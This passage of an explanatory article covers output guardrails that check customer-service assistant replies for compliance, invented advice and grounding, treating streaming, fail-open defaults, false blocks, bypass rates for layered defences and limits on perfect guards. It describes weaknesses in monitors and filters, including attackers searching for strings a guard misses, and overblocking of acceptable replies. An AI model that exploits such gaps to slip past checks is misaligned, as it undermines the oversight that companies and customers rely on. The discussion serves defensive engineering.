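# Output guardrails in customer-facing AI assistants: checking a reply for compliance, hallucinated advice and grounding before the user sees it

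## What an output guardrail is and what happens to a reply that passes through it

An output guardrail checks a language model's reply before the user sees it. It can release the reply, change it, replace it or withhold it. Shops, banks and delivery firms use these checks in the assistants that answer their customers because the large language model (LLM) behind them writes a new answer each time, and nobody at the company reads it before the customer does.

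Companies want an output guardrail to check that a reply is compliant, meaning that it follows the law, regulations and the company's own rules on what the assistant may say. They also want it to stop hallucinated advice, which is guidance the assistant has invented, such as a refund right or a procedure that does not exist. Finally, they want it to check that the reply is grounded, meaning that the source text given to the model supports every factual claim. A reply can meet one of these goals and fail another, and a check built for one may not be able to detect failures of the others.

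### A refund question from retrieval to delivery

NVIDIA's demonstration *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* includes a returns policy for a fictitious online retailer called ACME. Customers can return an item free of charge within 30 days of delivery if it is unworn and in its original packaging. After 30 days, staff may offer store credit at their discretion. Suppose a customer writes on day 40, "These trainers don't fit. Can I get my money back?"

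The message goes first to the input guardrail, if there is one, which checks it before the model answers. An ordinary question about trainers passes this check. The software then searches ACME's documents for passages close to the question, finds the 30-day rule and the clause on late returns, and puts both in the model's prompt with the question and the company's standing instructions. Engineers call answering with passages fetched from a document store "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG). The model then writes a draft that wrongly gives a 60-day limit, even though the 30-day rule is in its prompt: "Yes. Returns are open for 60 days, so send the trainers back and we will refund you in full."

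The output guardrail runs at this point. A grounding check might split the draft into claims, which are single factual statements that the software can test separately, and compare each one with the two passages. Neither passage supports "returns are open for 60 days", so the guardrail stops the draft and the customer receives something else.

Commercial toolkits follow the same order. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the manual for a gateway that sits between a company's application and its models, describes input checks, then the model, then output checks. On each side of the model, a company can set up to three checks that block and one that edits. The blocking checks run at the same time, and the editing check runs only if all of them pass. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes an equivalent sequence for Amazon's cloud service, which sends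 a reply unchanged if it passes and replaces it with a preset message or a masked version if it fails.

What an output check can catch depends on the text it receives. Databricks uses an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to assess a reply against stated criteria. For an output check, the judge receives only the reply, without earlier turns of the conversation, system instructions or data from tools. Databricks offers a ready-made "Hallucination" check that works this way and targets fabricated facts, invented statistics and false claims about products. In the trainers case, the judge would receive a sentence about a 60-day return window but no returns policy. Sixty days is an ordinary window, so nothing in the sentence would indicate that it is false. A shop with a short policy could get round this by pasting the policy into a custom check, whose prompt can be up to 5,000 characters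 long.

The check in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* requires the source text (up to 100,000 characters), the customer's question (up to 1,000) and the reply (up to 5,000). Both companies describe their product as a defence against hallucination, but of the two ready-made checks, only AWS's can test grounding.

### Controls that resemble an output guardrail

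An input guardrail cannot catch the 60-day error because it runs before the model has written the reply. It can save money, though. When an input guardrail blocks a message, AWS charges only for that check, whereas a blocked reply incurs charges for the input check, the generation and the output check. Some systems also save time by running the input check alongside the model. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library divides the work into a preflight stage before the model call, an input stage in parallel with it and an output stage that checks the generated text. A parallel check can still delay a reply. The product from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, holds a finished reply until the parallel check is done.

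Training adjusts the model so that good replies become more likely across all conversations, but it does not check the particular reply about to go out. It is also slower to change than a guardrail. If ACME shortens its return window, it can update the guardrail's source text the same afternoon, but it may have no way to retrain a model it rents from a vendor.

Scoring transcripts afterwards can use the same judge and criteria as an output guardrail. It might reveal that the assistant promised 60 days to forty customers last month, but by then those customers have posted their parcels. Several products let a company switch between the two modes. Databricks has a log-only setting, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that records a verdict and takes no action, so that a company can look for mistakes before enforcing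 anything. A company can also end up scoring transcripts by accident. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* explains that when a reply streams to the user, the Portkey gateway runs its "output guardrails" after the stream ends and only reports the result. Unless the application hides the text until that report arrives, the user sees the reply before it has been checked.

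An output guardrail can run too late when an assistant can also take actions. If ACME's assistant can issue refunds through a payment tool, the refund may go through before any guardrail checks the reply "I have refunded you". OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends separate checks on tool calls, and human approval before actions such as cancellations. In a system with several agents, OpenAI's output guardrails run only on the agent that produces the final answer.

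### How the three goals come apart

A bank's assistant might have a fund's fact sheet in its prompt and reply, "The fund charges 0.2% a year and holds shares in 500 companies. Buy it." Both figures match the fact sheet, so the reply is grounded. But "Buy it" is a personal recommendation, which the bank may have no permission to give through a chatbot. A grounding check would not flag it because it makes no factual claim.

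The trainers reply fails in the opposite way. ACME wants its assistant to talk about refunds, and the draft contains no forbidden words. A guard model, a model trained to classify text as allowed or forbidden under a list of categories, would normally allow it. For example, the main harm categories in Microsoft's content filter for its cloud models are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a false promise about shoes fits none of them. The promise might still break consumer law, but a compliance check could establish that only after something else had shown the promise to be false.

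Suppose that ACME did accept returns for 60 days until last month, and that the old page is still in the document store. If retrieval fetches that page, the same sentence is fully grounded, and the customer is misled even though the assistant invented nothing. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives a similar example. A user asks for the current interest rate, the assistant answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Microsoft's correction feature changes the reply to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The figure now agrees with the source, but the reply omits the date, which was the only thing that could have warned the customer that the rate might be old. Microsoft advises companies to keep their grounding sources accurate and up to date, which the check cannot do for them.

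In one of AWS's banking examples, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the reply gives it as the card's transaction charge. A grounding check that only looked for matching figures would let this false statement through, because the number does appear in the source. AWS scores relevance separately from grounding, because a reply can repeat the source faithfully without answering the question, as when a customer asks what a checking account costs and is told the late fee on a credit card.

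A reply can also be ungrounded but harmless. "Sorry to hear that. Going up half a size often helps" is not supported by ACME's returns policy, but few shops would want to block it. AWS offers its grounding check in two tiers. In the Classic tier, any information missing from the source lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier allows both. Classic is the default, although AWS states that it does not support conversational use. A company that builds a support assistant and keeps the default is therefore using the wrong tier.

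### What can happen to a flagged reply

When a reply passes the check, the customer notices only the delay. Mintlify's *Output Rails*, a guide to NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit on a documentation-hosting service, lists a delay of roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for a guard model and 200 to 500 milliseconds for a self-check by an LLM. A method that generates two more answers and tests whether they agree with the original takes about three times the normal response time. The guide describes no measurements behind these numbers, so they indicate little more than orders of magnitude. Companies can reduce the average delay by sending only suspicious replies to the slow check, as the delivery company DoorDash does with its two-tier design.

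The worst-case delay is far longer than the typical one. Databricks allows each check two attempts of up to 15 seconds each. Blocking checks run in parallel, so together they can take up to 30 seconds, and an editing check that runs after them can add another 30.

Redaction is the fastest intervention. The software replaces a name, an email address or a card number with a placeholder, which Mintlify estimates takes 10 to 50 milliseconds. It suits private data because the surrounding sentence still makes sense without it. Blanking out the "60 days" in the trainers reply would not improve it.

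A guardrail can rewrite the faulty part of a reply and keep the rest. Microsoft's correction feature corrects that part to match the source text, and Databricks lets a company describe the edit in a prompt, such as removing an offending sentence. Rewriting makes the customer wait for another model call, and the new wording can contain errors, so researchers have measured how rewriting changes replies.

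Regeneration discards the draft and prompts the model again, perhaps with an added instruction. Portkey suggests retrying with a modified prompt or falling back to a different model. Either way, the new draft must also be generated and checked. If a draft takes 4 seconds and a check 0.3, a customer whose first draft fails waits 8.6 seconds. If one draft in twenty fails, the average over all customers rises only from 4.3 seconds to about 4.5, so a report of average delay will barely reflect the longer waits.

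A fixed message takes almost no extra time but leaves the customer without an answer. Databricks's gateway returns only an error code, which the application of the company using it has to turn into a message. The remaining option is handoff, or passing the conversation to a human agent. The software does this instantly, but the customer may then wait minutes, or until the office opens.

Designers disagree about the order in which to try these actions. NVIDIA's demonstration goes straight from a low score to a fallback message or a human. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for employees who use LLMs at work that first rephrases or regenerates the reply, and calls on a person only when that fails. For the trainers, it would be odd to follow the second order blindly, because ACME's policy leaves late returns to the discretion of staff, and rewording the reply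 can't replace their decision. The right action is to hand the conversation to a member of staff and show the customer an accurate sentence about the 30-day rule while they wait.

### Streaming

Most chat assistants stream their replies, showing words on the screen as the model produces them. Streaming makes a slow model feel quick, but it conflicts with blocking, because a guardrail cannot withhold text that the customer has already read. To block a reply, a guardrail has to hold the text in a buffer until the check finishes. Databricks refuses streamed requests when a company has turned on output guardrails. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* leaves the choice to the developer. By default, all checks finish before any text appears. With streaming on, the checks run while the text is being shown, so violating content may appear briefly.

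Checking the reply in segments is the usual compromise. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the default segment at 200 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. If a model produces 50 tokens a second and the reply is 600 tokens long, checking the whole reply at once makes the customer wait 12 seconds plus the time of the check before seeing any text. With 200-token segments, the first text can appear after 4 seconds plus the time of one check.

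Each check then covers only part of the reply. NVIDIA carries the last 50 tokens of one segment into the next, so the second check runs on tokens 151 to 400. If token 100 belongs to the phrase "for final-sale items" and token 300 to "you cannot get a refund", no single check receives both the condition and the rule. If the second segment fails its check, the first has already reached the customer, who may be left with "Yes, you can return them" followed by an error. AWS warns of a related gap in its relevance check. One relevant segment makes the whole reply count as relevant, and a streamed reply that is irrelevant throughout is labelled irrelevant only at the end. A short refund answer avoids these problems because it fits inside one segment.

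NVIDIA's `stream_first` setting, which is on by default, sends each segment to the user before checking it. If the check then fails, the stream stops with an error, but the offending text is already on the user's screen. Enabling segment checks therefore doesn't stop users from seeing bad text unless the developer also turns `stream_first` off.

The other large vendors default to the safer mode. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which buffers and scans text before sending it, and an optional asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and cuts off the rest if the scan finds a problem. The asynchronous mode does not support masking. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same two modes and recommends the buffered one for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, the warning arrives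 within about 1,000 characters of the violation. The trainers reply is 92 characters long, so a customer could read all of it and several more sentences before such a late warning reached the application, which would then have to erase text from the customer's screen.

### When the check itself breaks down

A guardrail is another piece of software, often a model called over a network, and it can time out, crash or return a verdict that the program cannot read. A system fails open if it then releases the unchecked reply, and fails closed if it withholds the reply.

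Databricks fails closed, so a timeout, an error or an unreadable verdict blocks the request. The exception is a check in log-only mode, which silently lets the reply through if it breaks. Microsoft's content filter fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response carries an error note that the company's application has to look for. OpenAI's library also fails open by default, treating a check that could not run as one that found nothing. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe" and the strict alternative "Fail-Secure". The first term could easily mislead an engineer who knows it from railway signals or lifts, where a fault stops the machine.

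LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, part of the manual for a gateway that connects applications to many different models, describes one setting for when the gateway cannot reach the guardrail service and another for errors of any kind. Both fail closed by default, so if the check on a reply fails, the gateway returns an error even though the model generated the reply successfully. If the company changes the setting to fail open, the gateway returns the model's output unchanged. The company can also have the gateway retry a failed check, which lengthens the wait. With a limit of 5 seconds and one retry, a customer may wait 10 seconds for a check that never succeeds.

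Whether a guardrail should fail open or closed depends on how many replies are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the check is down for an hour in which the assistant drafts 1,000 replies, 20 of them unacceptable. A system that fails open delivers all 1,000, while one that fails closed blocks the 20 bad replies along with the 980 good ones. Delivering the 20 may be the less harmful mistake for a shop, but it may not be for a bank whose assistant might recommend a fund. If the bank has staff on duty, it can send every unchecked conversation to a person instead.

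### Counting the errors

Even a working guardrail makes two kinds of mistake. A false block is an acceptable reply that the guardrail stops or alters. JDA (2026), a user of Microsoft's cloud, reported a typical case in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, where a violence filter kept stopping a forensic engineering firm's replies that described forklift accidents from its own case files. A missed violation is an unacceptable reply that the guardrail releases. The base rate is the share of replies that are unacceptable before any check runs.

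In an invented example, an assistant drafts 10,000 replies, of which 2% are bad (the base rate). The guardrail catches 80% of the bad replies and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones.

| | Guardrail stops or alters | Guardrail releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies | 160 | 40 (missed violations) | 200 |
| Acceptable replies | 490 (false blocks) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

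Recall is the share of bad replies that the guardrail flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are truly bad: 160 out of 650, or about 25%. Three out of four interventions hit a customer whose answer was fine, although the guardrail wrongly stops only one good reply in twenty. Good replies are so much more common that a small error rate among them outweighs a large success rate among the bad ones. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good replies wrongly stopped, then

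precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

At a base rate of 20%, the same guardrail would have a precision of 80%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of bad replies than real traffic, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in use.

Desai and colleagues tested their system on synthetic business scenarios, split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. It had a recall of 68.2%, a precision of 40.5% and a false-positive rate of 78.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 50 cases, 22 unsafe and 28 safe, and the precision is far below the 92% given in the paper's introduction. If only 2% of cases were unsafe, error rates like these would push precision below 2%.

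The threshold is the score at which a guardrail switches from releasing a reply to blocking it. AWS lets a company set the minimum grounding score anywhere from 0 to 0.99 and suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational use. Raising it blocks more invented content but also more acceptable content. If a stricter setting raised recall in the table from 80% to 90% and the share of good replies blocked from 5% to 12%, the guardrail would catch 20 more bad replies and wrongly block 686 more good ones. Databricks' blocking checks have no adjustable threshold. The judge returns a confidence figure, but any flag blocks the reply regardless of that figure.

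Changing the threshold cannot help when a worse reply scores higher than a better one, as happened in NVIDIA's demonstration. With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail released a reply about refunds that scored 0.92, although the reply left out the 30-day limit. It blocked a reply that scored 0.58, which told a customer that nose rings were not returnable when the policy excludes only earrings. It also blocked a reply that scored 0.45, in which the assistant said it could not provide a phone number. That reply was honest, because the policy excerpt contains no phone number. NVIDIA counts the block as a success, but many companies would call it a false block. No threshold would release the honest reply and still stop the invented rule about nose rings, because the honest reply has the lower score.

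Detect and log-only modes let a company collect such scores on real traffic before it enforces anything. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading only the flagged replies. Recall takes more work, because the missed violations are among the replies that the guardrail did not flag. With the counts in the table, a reviewer would have to read about 234 of those replies, on average, to find one missed violation.

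## What mathematics says about the limits of checking replies

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that better engineering can remove both false blocks and missed violations from an idealised guardrail for some policies but not for others. For real assistants, the harder limits come from the rarity of bad replies, the consequences of each mistake and how often different checks make the same mistakes.

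### When a perfect guardrail can exist

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a set *B* of forbidden replies, where a reply is any finite string of characters. A guard is a program *F* that takes the user's prompt *u* and the reply *w*, always finishes, and returns 1 to block the reply or 0 to release it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden reply the model can produce, permissive if it releases every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that releases everything is permissive.

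The theorem concerns a model that can output any string at all, given the right prompt and the right random choices. For such a model,

an exact guard exists ⇔ *B* is decidable.

A set is decidable if some program can take any string and, after finitely many steps, correctly report whether the string is in the set. Some sets are not decidable. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

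A program that decides *B* can serve as the guard, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists and take any string *w*. A computer can try prompts and random choices one after another until the model outputs *w*. The search always ends, because the model can output every string. Running the guard on *w* with the prompt that produced it then shows whether *w* is forbidden. The search and the guard together decide *B*, so if *B* is undecidable, no exact guard can exist.

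When *B* is undecidable, every guard also errs on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, adding a list of the exceptions would produce a program that decides *B*. A sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted replies. The limit also applies to LLM guards and to guards that use randomness. Every randomised guard errs at least half the time on at least one reply.

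Amer and colleagues give examples of undecidable policies. One forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and permits every true one. Another forbids programs that would do something harmful if run. A shop's support assistant rarely has to enforce policies this general.

### What the theorem leaves open

Whether a reply contains a banned phrase is decidable. If a bank forbids its assistant to write "guaranteed returns", a simple program can scan each reply once and enforce the ban perfectly. But enforcing a list exactly may not achieve what the company wanted. For example, the false promise of a 60-day return window contains no phrase that ACME would think to ban. Logic-based checks try to address this by translating more of a written policy into rules that a program can decide.

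Real assistants also have a maximum reply length, so they can produce only finitely many replies. Every finite set is decidable, because a program can contain the full list. An exact guard therefore exists for any assistant with a length limit, and the theorem does not apply. But the list would be impractically long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^3000 possible replies of 600 tokens. A much shorter program may exist for a particular policy, but Amer and colleagues show that no general procedure can construct the exact guard from the length limit when the unrestricted policy is undecidable. ACME's problem is more ordinary, because nobody there has specified which replies are forbidden in enough detail for a program to follow.

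The theorem also sets no lower bound on average error and gives no reason to expect a particular error rate in practice. It counts strings without weighing them by how often they occur, so the infinitely many mistakes could all fall on replies that no customer ever receives. For any pattern of traffic and any tolerance δ > 0, some finite set of replies covers more than 1 − δ of the traffic. A guard that releases the permitted replies in this set and blocks everything else never misses a violation, and the chance that it blocks a good reply is below δ. This argument proves that such a guard exists but doesn't show how to find it.

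Attackers can look for the rare strings on which a guard fails. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least £500, the expected loss is at least 5p per use, however accurate the guard is on ordinary customers.

Software can sometimes control an assistant's actions exactly even when it can't control its text exactly. Suppose ACME forbids refunds above £100 without approval. Software that monitors every call to the payment tool, and can block any of them, enforces this rule exactly without having to work out what the assistant's words mean.

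### Rare violations and false alarms

If the guardrail's recall rises from 80% to 90% on the same 10,000 replies, of which 2% are bad, and it still blocks 5% of good replies, it stops 180 bad replies, misses 20 and blocks 490 good ones. Precision is 180/670, or about 27%, only slightly above the earlier 25%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 29%. Reducing false blocks from 5% to 1%, with recall still at 90%, would raise precision to 65%. The 5% is an assumption. Researchers have measured false-block rates for finance assistants, and the same calculation works with any rate.

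The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-block rate *f*,

odds that a flagged reply is bad = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*f*.

At a 2% base rate, the first factor is 1/49. The guardrail above has *r*/*f* = 18, so it flags 18 bad replies for every 49 good ones. For at least half of the flags to be right, *r*/*f* must be 49 or more. With 90% recall, the guardrail can flag no more than about 1.8% of good replies.

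Some measured ratios are far lower. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models detect fabricated citations. At a 2% base rate, OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged were false alarms. This implies the model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. A higher base rate raises precision, but may not raise it enough. At a base rate of 8%, no model in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of predictive monitoring, combined a low miss rate with reliable flags.

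Precision also depends on which harmless cases a test contains. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%. Precision rose to 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and fell to 3.9% when they were all difficult. A shop that tests its refund check mostly on greetings and delivery questions will therefore overestimate the check's precision on real conversations about refunds.

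### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Whether a precision of 27% is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is a violation, given everything the check has found. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a good reply and C_release the cost of releasing a bad one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_block, and releasing has an expected cost of *p* × C_release. Blocking is cheaper when

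(1 − *p*) × C_block < *p* × C_release,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_release).

Suppose blocking a good reply costs £4 of a human agent's time. The table shows the guardrail with 90% recall and 5% false blocks applied to three invented kinds of mistake, each occurring in 2% of 10,000 replies.

| Mistake | C_release | Threshold for *p* | Cost if company releases everything | Cost with guardrail | Cost if company blocks everything |
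|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tip about shoe sizes | £1 | 80% | £200 | £1,980 | £39,200 |
| False promise of a refund | £40 | 9% | £8,000 | £2,760 | £39,200 |
| Unauthorised advice to buy a fund | £2,000 | 0.2% | £400,000 | £41,960 | £39,200 |

A flagged reply has a 27% chance of being bad. For the sizing tip, this is far below the 80% threshold, so the shop should release the reply despite the flag. For the refund promise, it is well above the 9% threshold, so the shop should block the reply, even though nearly three out of four blocked replies are fine. Low precision alone therefore doesn't justify turning a guardrail off.

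At the bank, 20 of the 9,330 replies that pass the check (0.21%) are bad. This is slightly above the bank's threshold of 0.2%, so even a reply that passes is too risky to send. Until the bank has a better check, handing every such conversation to a person costs less than relying on this one.

The rule requires a true probability, but most guardrails return a score. A grounding score of 0.7 from AWS does not mean the reply has a 30% chance of being wrong. A company has to compare scores with human labels on its own traffic to learn how often replies with each score are bad, and repeat the comparison when the base rate changes.

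### How false blocks add up

Adding more checks reduces missed violations, but it also gives each good reply more chances to fail. Suppose that three independent checks each wrongly flag 3% of good replies, and that any one of them can block. A good reply passes all three with probability 0.97³, or 91.3%, so the combined false-block rate is 8.7%. In general, for checks with false-block rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the combined rate is

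1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₖ).

The checks' miss rates multiply, so if each check misses 20% of bad replies, all three miss only 0.8% of them. In the 10,000 replies, the three checks together would catch about 198 of the 200 bad ones but also block about 856 good ones.

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, applied this arithmetic to a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots. Most of the layers check users' messages for attacks, so the example shows the effect of stacking checks in general and does not test output guardrails. Patil estimated each layer's false-positive rate from published literature. The highest were 3.5% for a filter that judges the meaning of messages and 2.5% for a detector of unusual conversations. If every layer could block on its own, the combined false-positive rate would be 7.8%, which Patil calls unacceptable for public services.

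Patil's remedy is to let three of the layers flag replies without blocking them. If only 30% of those flags become blocks, and another layer runs on only a small share of traffic, the total falls to about 2.6%. The 30% is a modelling choice. At 50%, the total would be about 4%.

Patil also simulated four of the layers on 1,436 scenarios, half of them harmless. The layers flagged 13.8% of the harmless scenarios, and the rule for turning flags into blocks reduced this to 2.9%. The reduction came entirely from single messages. Among 150 harmless conversations of several turns, the rule left the rate at 14.0%, even though Patil had used those same conversations to set the anomaly detector's baseline. Support conversations usually have several turns, so 14.0% is the more relevant figure. The rule also let more attacks through, since the layers flagged 72.9% of attacks but blocked only 29.3%.

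### When checks make the same mistakes

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the checks fail independently. If three checks with the rates above all fail on exactly the same replies, they miss 20% of bad replies, the same as a single check, instead of 0.8%. False blocks fall from 8.7% to 3%.

For two checks that each miss a share *m* of bad replies, and whose misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

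*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 20%, independent checks both miss 4%. A correlation of only 0.25 doubles this to 8%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that models judging the same claims make correlated errors. Using models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot. The overlap may be larger in guardrails, where one model usually judges another's writing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. A stronger judge may therefore miss fewer errors than a weak one, but those it does miss may be harder for a second model to catch.

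A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper, faster "decision models". The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and chaining the two kinds brought only small gains.

Judges that share inputs can make the same mistake even if their models are not similar. If retrieval fetches ACME's outdated returns page, a second judge from another company will approve the same wrong answer as the first, because both check it against that page.

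Patil's estimate of an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If they do, multiplying the four estimated bypass rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% gives 0.045%. For correlated failures, Patil interpolates between this product and the bypass rate of the weakest layer. The paper lists success rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for low, moderate and high correlation, but its formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. Even 4.3% is nearly 100 times the independent estimate. In the simulation, 43.6% of the attacks were caught only by the filter for meaning. For the layer that tracks risk across a conversation and for the anomaly detector, the share was 0.3% or less each.

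### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

The most ambitious case for layering comes from FlowX.AI, a vendor of AI systems for businesses. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a design named HALO. They accept that every model will sometimes invent things and argue that the surrounding system can stop the inventions from reaching users unnoticed. HALO has six layers:

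1. The model answers from approved documents.
2. A fixed workflow limits what it can do.
3. An LLM judge and a text-matching program check the output.
4. The system withholds the answer when evidence is thin.
5. It logs every step.
6. It monitors quality over time and tests corrections.

Răduță and colleagues give the rate at which errors escape as "the product of the layers' individual misses". For a given reply, this multiplication applies mainly to the judge and the text matcher, because not all six layers are detectors. Approved documents lower the base rate of errors, logging and long-term monitoring help after a bad reply has gone out, and withholding an answer is mostly a response to the third layer's scores. The product also leaves out the good replies that the judge and the text matcher each block.

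The text matcher is a sensible second check because it looks for values in the source without using a language model. If a model extracts €1,243.56 from an invoice for €1,234.56, exact matching will find the error, however plausible the number looks. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people had marked unsupported passages. Its recall was 84.2% and its precision 41.5%. About 35% of the responses were bad, so these figures imply that the matcher flagged roughly 64% of the good ones. If only 2% of responses were bad and the matcher's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be below 3%. It worked best on text generated from structured records. On question answering, which is closest to a support assistant's work, precision was 20.7% even in this test.

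Averaging the judge's score with the matcher's lowered AUROC instead of raising it as expected. The judge's score alone had an AUROC of 0.846 with one model and 0.843 with another, and the averaged scores had 0.841 and 0.837, although average precision rose slightly. Răduță and colleagues conclude that averaging is the wrong way to combine the signals, which is plausible, but they did not test a better one. Withholding the half of responses with the lowest matching scores raised the share of good responses among the rest from 65.1% to 76.0%. This would leave half the users without an answer, and 24% of the answers delivered would still contain a hallucination.

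The paper's insurance case, in which hallucinations fall from 28% to 8%, uses illustrative numbers. The test covers two of the six layers, so it cannot establish how the whole design performs. Răduță and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge's errors remain correlated with the generator's and that some errors will get through. Their evidence supports using a text matcher for structured data such as invoice totals, but not a claim of zero errors.

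### Guarantees from labelled examples

Conformal methods start from an error rate that the company will tolerate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. Their guarantees are about average error, so they do not conflict with the decidability theorem.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a reply into claims, score each claim for confidence and delete those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take *n* example questions with known answers. For each example they find the lowest threshold at which the shortened reply is correct and remains correct at every stricter setting. If α is the tolerated error rate, they sort these *n* values and use the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

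P(everything left in the new reply is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, the method uses the 90th smallest of the examples' lowest safe thresholds. The new question also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the examples, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so there is a 90% chance that the chosen threshold is strict enough. This holds even when the confidence scores are poor, though the method then deletes more claims. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto used the method to raise the share of fully correct GPT-4 biographies from about 30% to 80%, while keeping most of the claims.

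Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, had already extended the idea from correct answers to other kinds of error, including missed violations. A company can collect *n* replies that it knows to be bad and choose the least strict setting at which

(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 bad replies and a 5% limit on misses, the guardrail may miss at most nine. With fewer than 19 bad replies, even catching every one is not enough, and the method falls back on the strictest setting. If 2% of replies are bad, a company would have to read about 950 to find 19 bad ones.

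This guarantee does not limit false blocks, so a guardrail that blocks everything satisfies it. It also requires an error measure that never rises as the guardrail becomes stricter. Misses meet this condition, but the total loss from the threshold rule does not, because a stricter setting reduces the loss from misses while increasing the loss from false blocks. If the measure can rise, the original guarantee can fail by almost any amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved guarantees for such measures when the procedure that picks the setting is sufficiently stable.

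Both guarantees are averages over all questions. If 80% of questions are about opening hours and the rest are about refunds, an assistant that answers 98% of the opening-hours questions correctly needs to get only 58% of the refund questions right to reach 90% overall. A company that cares most about refunds would have to calibrate on refund questions separately.

The other assumption is exchangeability, which means the labelled examples and the new cases are so alike that their order carries no information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens without it. When they set the threshold on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to replies from other models, factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell well below the target when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.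 Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but many more replies were then empty. An empty reply counts as factual because it contains no false claims, so a company could meet its target while leaving customers without an answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes generating replies that already score highly instead of deleting claims afterwards, and reports more useful replies at the same target.

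The guarantee from conformal prediction can fail even when only the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. With unchanged settings, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the researchers changed only the temperature, which controls how concentrated the probability is on the model's top choices, or the numerical precision of the model's weights, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case to 50.8%. One remedy is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and apply the strictest threshold. A company that rents its model can do this only if the vendor discloses the settings.

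## Tests of checks for grounding and invented facts

Small specialised detectors now score almost as well as LLM judges on the same grounding tests, and they run far faster. But most of these tests are easier than real support traffic, and a reply can pass a perfect grounding check and still be false.

### Six ways to detect an unsupported reply

The simplest detectors measure how much of the reply's wording also appears in the source. If ACME's policy reads "Returns are open for 30 days" and the assistant writes "Returns are open for 60 days", five of the six words match, an overlap of 83%. A fair paraphrase such as "You have a month to send things back" shares no words with the policy and scores zero. Other detectors compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. These detectors can recognize the paraphrase but still miss the wrong number, because the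 policy and the incorrect reply are both about the length of a return window.

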